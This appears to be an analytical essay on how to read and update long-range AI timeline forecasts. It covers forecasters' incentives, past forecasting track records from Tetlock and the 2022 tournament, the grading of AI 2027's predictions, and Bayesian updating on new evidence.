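| November 2023 | 2027 | The year when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote |
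| January 2026 | December 2030 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The project discloses this and marks the first two medians as guesses. But Kokotajlo's median appears to drop by 20 years during 2020, and some of that drop may come from the change of question. People could lose the ability to change the outcome well before AI outperforms every expert. Mowshowitz lists six things that "timelines" can refer to, including the time until AI has a particular capability, until it affects the physical world, until human decisions stop mattering and until everyone is dead.

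### Forecasters with something to sell

Company leaders who oversee products and fundraising also give some of the most widely quoted dates for AGI. After Google's developer conference in May 2026, Hassabis told a reporter that current AI agents were essentially a practice run for AGI. Remarks like this promote a product and forecast transformative AI at the same time.

The argument from incentives runs as follows:

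1. Leaders of AI companies benefit when investors, customers and job applicants believe that AGI is near.
2. They pay little for being wrong, because their forecasts are vague and the deadlines are years away.
3. They will therefore tend to give dates that are too early, whether or not they do it deliberately.

Gary Marcus, whom Voss quotes, goes further and says claims of imminent AGI are marketing by people who "don't know the original definitions or are deliberately lowering the bar". Lowering the bar is the subtler danger, because a company that chooses its own definition of AGI can make an early forecast come true.

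Benaich invests in some of the robotics and biology companies he praises, which he discloses. Money isn't the only motive, because forecasters who want action also have a reason to prefer alarming dates. Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause in frontier AI development in the same post where they forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

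Company leaders have exaggerated less than these plausible premises imply. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the leaders only a little too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters, who have no AI products to sell, underestimated progress the most, so trusting them over the leaders would have given worse predictions.

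Todd's factor of one to three can't simply be applied to AGI, because it comes from claims about the next few months, which leaders can base on unreleased models they have seen. They have no such advantage in forecasting a milestone that depends on unsolved problems. If Hassabis's two to three years stretched by that factor, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035, with the same latest date he gave in December 2025.

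Incentives also don't explain the differences between leaders well. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave much earlier dates than Hassabis, which could be because Anthropic depended on outside investors and Google didn't. But Tom's Guide attributes part of Hassabis's change of mind in 2026 to progress with AI agents, and forecasters outside the companies also moved to earlier dates that year.

A motive to exaggerate makes a statement weaker evidence without making the opposite more likely. Suppose that someone gives automated coding a 20% chance of arriving by 2029. If it is on the way, there's a 90% chance that researchers at AI companies will say so. If it isn't, there's still a 60% chance, because of hype. Hearing them say it should raise the 20% to

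(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

If they all stayed silent, the probability should fall to about 6%. Their silence would be much more informative than their enthusiasm. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead made this point without numbers in April, when they gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research soon. They also noted that these researchers repeated their predictions in private, where they have less reason to advertise.

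### Arguments with a missing premise

Another source of confusion is reasoning that uses one kind of forecast as proof of another. Each of these arguments needs a premise that people rarely state:

| Stated premise | Missing premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are spending over $700 billion in a year. | Only transformative AI could repay this, and the companies are right to expect it. | Transformative AI is near. |
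| A new AI product disappointed people. | The product shows how fast AI in general is improving. | Transformative AI is far off. |
| AI has nearly reached the maximum score on a very hard test. | The skills on the test are the main thing that AI still lacks. | AGI is close. |
| Test scores are rising no faster than before. | AGI would require a sudden break in the trend. | AGI is not close. |

The premise about spending is doubtful because ordinary growth in cloud computing could pay for much of the equipment, and a company may spend heavily just to avoid falling behind.

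People are tempted to draw conclusions about AI from a disappointing product because they use products and rarely see research results. In 2025 Benaich predicted that shopping by AI agents would take off, and set thresholds of 5% of large retailers' online sales or $5 billion of advertising aimed at agents. Neither threshold was reached, and he graded the prediction as a miss. Lee notes that agents did buy things, but on a small scale. Sales depend on retailers, payment rules and customers' trust as well as on what the agents can do.

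Quality also varies from one model to the next. Benaich found Anthropic's Opus 4.6 good, Opus 5 a step back and Opus 5.5 good again. If task time horizons double every four months, a model with half the horizon that the trend predicts is only four months behind. Transformative AI would be delayed by years only if the growth rate fell, and one release can't establish that. Naam's version of the argument is better because it uses months of data on employees' work rather than one product's reception.

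A high test score can mislead in the other direction. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Todd had forecast a score of 97% for 2030. The best result was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Over the same period, AI had no large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters had expected. Evidently, AI needed more than the ability to solve such problems to transform the economy.

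It can even be unclear whether AI has beaten a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with connecting software adapted to the model, but 62.7% with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses for every company. A test of something AI is known to lack would be better evidence about AGI. Benaich's prediction about an agent that halves its failure rate after a month on the job is a good example, because Hassabis names continuous learning as one of the missing pieces.

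Marcus makes the argument in the last row. He points out that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September, up from 163, without breaking the trend. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the new model a sudden leap, but it doesn't show that AGI is far off, since a steady exponential trend can reach a distant threshold within a few years.

### When near-term results do bear on the date

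Readers who distinguish these forecasts can wrongly treat them as unrelated. Near-term measurements are little help in judging whether AGI will arrive in 2045 or 2060. But if a forecaster expects a milestone within two years, precursor systems should appear within months, and their absence would be strong evidence against the forecast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, used this approach on their own scenario. They compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened, and in February estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. In the scenario, which they published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. If a milestone is T months after the start of the scenario and real progress runs at a fraction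 p of the predicted pace, the milestone arrives after T / p months:

| Pace compared with the scenario | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

Revising the pace from 65% to 75% brings the dates forward by four to six months. This calculation is not a full forecast, because it assumes a constant pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect. For a milestone 25 years away in the scenario, the same revision would bring the date forward by five years, from 38 years away to 33. But a pace measured over 15 months can't be expected to last for three decades.

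Disputes about the near dates are largely over which measurements to use. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Naam would rely instead on how well AI does the ordinary work of OpenAI's and Google's staff. Mowshowitz was surprised that the METR report changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their internal work was going.

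Kokotajlo and Erdil ended their conversation with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If 2027 ends with such robots but no superintelligence, Kokotajlo's forecast will have failed 13 months after he made it, and Erdil's median of 2040 will still be untested.

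## How accurate past forecasts have been

Nobody will be able to test a forecast like Erdil's 2040 date for years, but forecasters do have track records on questions that already have answers. Those records help in judging the 2040 date only if people who are accurate over a few months or years are also accurate over decades. Some of the best evidence on this comes from outside AI, where a few long-range forecasts are old enough to grade.

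### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s. Most of the forecasts looked five years ahead or less, but he also asked two small groups about the next 25 years. The last of those 25-year periods ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

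In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries and groups would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question about a similar list. They also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would move or regions would break away. Tetlock counted people as specialists if they worked on the topic, which gave him 15 on nuclear proliferation across the two years and nine on borders. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

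He picked these topics to give forecasters a fair chance. Nobody can predict who will be US president in 25 years, but borders and nuclear arsenals rarely change, and the causes of those changes often build up for years.

The table shows average Brier scores, where 0 is perfect. The benchmark is a forecast that gives every country the same probability, equal to how often the event happened. It is hard to beat because nobody knew those frequencies in advance.

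| | Benchmark | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists forecast nuclear proliferation better than non-specialists, even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear in that time, while non-specialists gave 52%. They also raised fewer false alarms, as 23% of their forecasts above 50% were wrong, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes over any time span.

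Errors grew with time on both topics, and 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Part of the increase came from having more changes to predict, since a change had occurred in 10% of the border questions after five years and in 23% after 25. But forecasters also lost most of their lead over the benchmark on borders, where their error was about a third below the benchmark's at ten years and only about an eighth below it at 25. The nuclear specialists' error was still half the benchmark's.

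So specialists' short-range skill did carry over to long-range forecasts of nuclear proliferation, the field where they had some. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people understand the engineering needed to build a bomb much better than the politics that change borders. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

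Only three countries on the lists went nuclear, so the specialists' lead depends on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the samples were small, the period was calm and the questions favored forecasters. Their best reply to a skeptic who could call the result luck is that the specialists stayed ahead when the scoring covered only those three countries, and also when it treated Iran as if it had built a bomb.

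Another check is more worrying for anyone forecasting transformative AI. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave, on average, a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-specialists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in those years, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-specialists. The question of transformative AI resembles this one more than the other two, since transformative AI would be unprecedented and a single event would decide who had been right.

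The study also tested whether people's short-range and long-range forecasts fit together. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in n periods is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the risk of an event stays about the same from year to year, someone who gives it a 20% chance in five years should give it 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it by less than this for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists, who made the best short-range forecasts, also came closest to this formula. Constant risk is a doubtful assumption for AI, so the formula may not be a fair standard for AI forecasts.

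### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Tetlock's study is unusual because he wrote precise questions, recorded probabilities and returned to them decades later. Luke Muehlhauser searched for other forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and explained in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* why he learned little from them.

Many past forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might or might not include a chess computer. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to grade, because it can be compared with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. When researchers tried to grade a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over, they found two sources that disagreed substantially,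 one of which started counting at 15.

Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities, so their accuracy is hard to judge. A forecaster whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each one, but badly overconfident if they were 90% confident. Verbal descriptions of likelihood are often too vague to replace numbers. In 1961 the US military told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success, and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against.

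Muehlhauser also describes problems with interpreting forecasters' scores. A high score may only mean that the questions were easy, and most old studies include no simple forecasting method to compare the forecasters with. Hardly anyone planned to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Few studies were designed to show why some people did better than others, and it is unclear how well the results of any of the studies apply to other kinds of questions.

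Forecasts can also be graded incorrectly. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of several hundred old forecasts, and the researchers treated every one as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

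He did find that people often exaggerate Tetlock's earlier work by citing it to show that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. By Tetlock's measure, experts' accuracy was low even one or two years ahead, when they predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and it fell only slightly, to about 13%, at three to five years.

### Always 20 years away?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts disagreed widely. The experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

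Twenty years is a convenient distance for a forecast because it is soon enough to interest people, but nobody will be able to check it for a long time. The idea that AI is always 20 years away also suggests a simple reason to ignore any new date.

Forecasts no longer stay a constant distance away, and in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers the dates have moved earlier. In 2016 the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away. At that distance, the 2024 survey would have given 2069, but it gave 2042, which was 18 years away, as Portfolio reports. Other forecasters are now outside the 15-to-25-year range. Hassabis says two to three years and Kokotajlo about one, while the overall median of LEAP's experts is roughly 30 years away.

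A skeptic could reply that the last two surveys of researchers gave dates 24 and 18 years away, as Armstrong and Sotala would have expected. The next survey will help to settle this. If researchers' forecasts have only reached the usual distance and stay about 18 years away, a survey at the end of 2026 should give a date of about 2044.

The shrinking distance to the forecast dates is good evidence that forecasters are no longer giving the same number of years out of habit, but not that the new dates are right, since enthusiasm could move them as much as real progress could. The nearest dates have a clear advantage over the old ones because they can be checked soon.

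### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast individually and in teams, and the institute gave prizes for persuasive explanations. Some questions could be scored within a few years and others not until 2100. For the distant ones, the institute rewarded participants for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers, since it couldn't wait for the outcomes.

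By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the institute graded them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The biggest surprises were in AI. A summary of the report, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
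|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. Experts predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The simplest explanation is that experts tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, which would explain why they did better than superforecasters on AI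 and worse on hydrogen.

Individual forecasters of both kinds easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple methods, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, which suits both methods. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

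The institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, hoping the early results would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters disagree about 2100 about as much as everyone else does, so a reader can't use track records to choose between their estimates. Short-range accuracy could still be useful at long range, but nobody knows yet which estimates for 2100 are right.

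Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters also gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, and its experts 2046. The criteria for advanced AI were stricter than Metaculus' easier criteria for AGI and looser than its harder ones. Forecasters gave their final answers on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Some of the long-range answers were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median for the same event before 2100 was 3%, although the longer period includes the shorter one. The survey offered no prizes, which may explain some of the carelessness. The difference is too small to matter much for planning, but it suggests that people hadn't thought very hard about either number.

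### Forecasts made in 2025

Todd compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had predicted slower progress than occurred. AI researchers did somewhat better than superforecasters and the public.

Todd had also made forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel in August 2025, and described them as rushed. Three of the outcomes were within the forecast ranges or on course to be, and the other two forecasts were much too low. Todd predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard competitive programming problems, would be 23% by the end of 2026. That was well above what most panelists expected, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 94% by September.

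Todd blames two mistakes for forecasts like these. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, Todd misread low scores. Test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a correct answer, not the score, grow at a steady rate. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 10% to 18%, so the two gains are about the same amount of progress, though the first looks much smaller on a graph.

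By the same arithmetic, the FrontierMath forecast implied much slower progress than occurred. The score rose from 40% (odds of 0.67) to 94% (odds of 15.7) in nine months, so the odds grew about 23-fold and doubled about every two months. Todd's forecasts of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030 imply a doubling every six to eight months. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

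*AI 2027* was the main forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, later revised to 75%, combines very different results. For example, the scenario, published in April 2025, had the leading AI company reaching a value of $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as predicted.

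Other measures varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario has AI improving from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario.
- Computing power grew mostly on schedule, although probably no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5.
- AI sped up research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of 2025.

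METR's 80% time horizon moved at either 104% or 66% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, depending on whether the comparison is with the published graph, which contained an error, or the corrected one. The overall grade also depends on the method. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. *AI 2027* has the same problems Muehlhauser found with forecasts from the 1960s, even though its authors wrote it to be easy to check and graded it within a year.

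Kokotajlo and colleagues' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates, so progress slower than the scenario's pace only partly counts against their forecasts.

Not all forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo.

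### A mathematics problem solved 28 years early

The clearest recent miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous unsolved problem was about 2054, according to Todd. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Software has checked every step of the proof.

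The Riemann hypothesis clearly counts as the kind of problem the question described, so the wording does not excuse the researchers. In the 2023 round of the survey, Grace and colleagues summarized this milestone as solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

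The summary refers to "problems" in the plural, and AI had solved more than one. In September 2026 OpenAI had already published a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

The miss is slightly larger under the survey's definition of "feasible". Researchers estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. If a lab solved the problem in November 2026, it had probably been feasible since late 2025, about a year after the survey.

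The role of the mathematician matters more. Anthropic's proof was a collaboration, and a survey respondent might have imagined an AI working alone. The summary wording doesn't mention human help, but other forecasts of this event did set a rule about it:

| Forecaster | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, 2024 | A leading lab could solve such problems within a year if it tried | 50% by about 2054 |
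| LEAP's median expert, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helps | 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users | An AI working independently solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | 50% by December 2035 |

The panel's question, as Murphy and colleagues describe it, clearly covers what happened in November, so the panel's forecast was wrong by decades. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) remains open pending journal publication, and its judges could decide that Claude didn't work independently.

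The LEAP experts did better than the researchers, but the result should have surprised them too. If the chance was the same each year, 60% by 2040 means about 6% a year, or about 8% by November 2026. They also disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who did expect it. He predicted it in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

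This miss doesn't clearly show that the researchers forecast badly, because a median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026. If the chance was the same each year, a median 29 years away implies about a 5% chance that the event happens within two years. AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks in 2023, so even a well-calibrated group would be expected to make one or two misses that large, and picking out the worst one afterward makes any group look bad.

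The order in which the researchers expected things to happen is better evidence against their forecasts. In 2023 they thought AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 22 years, and solve famous open problems in 27 years. AI has done the mathematics first. The researchers seem to have ranked the tasks by how hard they are for people, which put famous open problems last. For AI it probably mattered more that a computer can check a proof, which makes proofs easy to train on.

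The researchers' dates were even less consistent in the 2024 survey. They put HLMI, when machines beat people at every task, at 2042, twelve years before machines would solve a famous mathematics problem. Both dates could be right, since a machine could beat every living mathematician and still be unable to solve a problem that none of them has solved. But on these dates, solving the problem would come too late to be an early warning of HLMI.

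### What short-range errors imply for distant dates

Apart from *AI 2027* and the software test, the recent forecasts that were wrong about AI's abilities underestimated them. Forecasts that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now have held up.

The economic forecasts deserve less credit than this suggests. The economy usually changes little in 18 months, so a forecast of no change would also have been right. That kind of forecast was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament too. The forecasters may well understand how slowly AI spreads, but they would have got the same results by assuming that 2026 would resemble 2024.

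A forecasting error on one task is weak evidence about tasks of a different kind, so the errors about capability don't justify moving every long-range date earlier by the same factor. The largest misses were in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, and no comparable record exists for plumbing, nursing or managing a company. The mathematics problem took two years instead of about 30, which is 15 times as fast. Dividing the same survey's 18 years to HLMI by 15 would put HLMI in early 2026, and machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people.

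The misses are also not independent, because they come from a single boom, as the errors in revenue forecasts do. The forecasts for MATH, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Riemann hypothesis all underestimated how quickly language models would improve.

Many forecasters have already reacted to that surprise. Todd's forecasts improved once they followed the faster trend, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier during 2026. A reader who moves one of these newer forecasts even earlier, because older forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, counts the same evidence twice.

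The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how much a short-range record can change a long-range forecast. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by 2050 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 20.5%, and the AI experts' was 46%, although only five experts answered. A reader who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 would now have some reason to trust the experts more, because they gave the four AI results in the table above an average probability 2.5 times as high as the superforecasters did.

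If the four results amount to one surprise, the experts now get 71% of the weight (2.5 / 3.5). If they are four independent surprises, the ratios multiply to about 65, and the experts get 98%.

| How the reader counts the results | Weight on the AI experts | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any results | 50% | 33% |
| One surprise | 71% | 39% |
| Four independent surprises | 98% | 46% |

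The first of these updates is closer to the truth, and it adds only 6 percentage points. Even the larger one adds just 13, because the experts who were right about the tests were unsure about 2050. These updates leave out everything people have learned since 2022, which matters far more than which group was right. But they do show that knowing who was right about test scores is a weak guide to what will happen decades later.

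Tetlock's results suggest that a short-range record is a better guide to long-range accuracy when forecasters know which steps remain and roughly how long each takes, as his nuclear specialists did. AI forecasters can track computing power and test scores about as well as those specialists tracked a country's progress, but they don't agree on which steps remain between a system that proves theorems and one that transforms the economy. A forecaster who has been right about every step so far can therefore still be wrong by decades about when that transformation will happen.

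The tournament's next questions will be resolved in 2030, eight years after the forecasts, and will be the first test of its participants' medium-range forecasts. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

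## How to interpret and update a long-range claim

Most long-range AI forecasts won't resolve for years, so for now a reader has to judge them by what they refer to and how the forecaster reached them. Five steps cover most of the work:

1. State the target in a form that someone else could check, and decide whether it is a capability, its deployment or a change in society.
2. Find the whole distribution, or at least an early date, the median and a late date.
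3. Identify the conditions under which the forecast holds.
4. Find out which method produced the date and what evidence went into it.
5. Write down what should have happened a year from now if the forecast is right, and if it is wrong.

### Applying the steps to a claim about 2027

On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The title of their post includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

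The target is a capability, defined by whether a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the best human researchers. Such a system could exist inside one company for months before outsiders knew. No company is likely to face that exact choice, so outsiders would have to infer the answer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) raises a similar problem for regulators, who need to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

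The distribution is wider than the title suggests. "Probably" means a chance above 50%, but the authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which leaves the same range for it arriving later or never. In August, Lifland still saw a 10% chance that an automated coder, an easier milestone, would not arrive until after October 2070.

The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much, and that is no longer a safe assumption. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down in an essay on September 12, ETV Bharat reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express. Suppose that a reader accepts a 60% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, but thinks there is a 25% chance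 of a slowdown that would cut the figure to 10%. The overall chance is then

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%

A reader who agrees with the authors about the technology can therefore still think the event unlikely.

METR's report on Anthropic was the authors' most important source. They also ran several calculations. One extrapolates how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up software research, and gives July or December 2027, depending on whether the authors trust what staff say about their own productivity. Several of the calculations start from figures that Anthropic or its staff supplied, so they provide little evidence about whether other companies are moving as fast.

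The forecasters' preferred evidence also changed twice during the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* called METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. By August their favorite method was coding uplift, and in November METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace influenced them most. The changes were reasonable because new data had appeared each time, but a forecaster who applies the same method every quarter is easier to judge.

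Finally, the reader should decide what to look for in late 2027. If the forecast is right, AI systems should by then supply most of the important ideas for new models, and progress should be well over twice as fast as before. If it is wrong, people will probably still supply those ideas, and the speedup may have leveled off. Naam points out that influential forecasts imply AI will by then be able to do tasks that take people years, so companies' records of real work should also show an obvious change.

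Some obvious candidates for this list are poor tests. OpenAI's agents completed 13% of research tasks of four to eight hours in March 2026 and 35% in October. If the odds of success keep growing at that rate, they will complete about 83% by October 2027. A high score would therefore be consistent with both an intelligence explosion and a continuation of the trend.

### How far evidence should move a forecast

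Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. If H is a claim and E is a new result, then

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E if H) / [P(H) × P(E if H) + P(not H) × P(E if not H)]

Take someone who gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving within five years. A company then announces an impressive result, and the person thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing it by now if the claim is true. How much the result should matter depends on how likely it was if the claim is false:

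| Chance of the result if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim after the result | Probability if the result doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |

The result is equally impressive in both rows, but the ratio between the first two columns is 1.6 in the upper row and 8 in the lower one. A timeline should change a lot only when the evidence is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

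The same method gives the effect on a median date. Suppose the person also gave a 50% chance within 15 years, and the result doesn't change the relative likelihood of the later years. Raising the five-year chance to 41% moves the median from 15 years away to a little over 10, and raising it to 77% moves the median to less than five years away.

Here is the same calculation for a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, for someone who starts at 45%. The likelihoods are only illustrative:

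| What happens by late 2027 | Chance if the forecast is right | Chance if it is wrong | Probability if it happens | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 99% | 97% | 46% | 21% |
| Agents complete 80% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks | 95% | 55% | 59% | 8% |
| AI supplies most of the key ideas for a leading model | 70% | 5% | 92% | 21% |

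A new record would provide almost no evidence, though it would probably get the most headlines. An easy test can still be informative if AI fails it. For example, if agents were still failing a large share of day-long tasks in late 2027, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

People who start with different beliefs can react differently to the same evidence without either of them making a mistake. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes after METR's report because he had already made major ones. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. If the report was six times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, someone who had given fast progress a 90% chance should move to 98%, and someone who had given it 30% should move to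 72%.

The size of the update also depends on earlier reports. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times from much the same data. For anyone who had already taken account of that estimate, METR's report was less surprising and should have counted for less. With a ratio of 2 instead of 6, the person at 30% should move only to 46%.

The probabilities a person might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to the probability they hold now. In the lower row of the first table, the person gives the result a 31% chance of appearing, and would move to 77% if it appears and 9% if it doesn't. The average is 31% × 77% + 69% × 9%, or about 30%, which is their starting probability. Someone who feels sure that next year's results will shorten their timeline should therefore shorten it now.

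The rule also applies when a forecast date passes and the predicted event hasn't happened. Ord expects some critics to treat the end of 2027 as proof that people who worry about advanced AI were wrong. A reader might give equal weight to a fast model, which gives a 60% chance of a superhuman researcher by then, and a slow model, which gives 5%. If no such researcher appears, the weight on the fast model should fall from 50% to about 30%. The fast model would lose credibility but wouldn't be refuted, because it gave this outcome a 40% chance.

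### Milestones and conditional questions

A forecast for 2045 can be partly checked earlier if the forecaster says what should happen before then. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. They cite an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters repeatedly predicted scores on AI tests. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters were still predicting scores that were too low. So regular feedback helps some forecasters, but nobody knows yet whether people who forecast AI accurately over a year or two are also right about distant dates.

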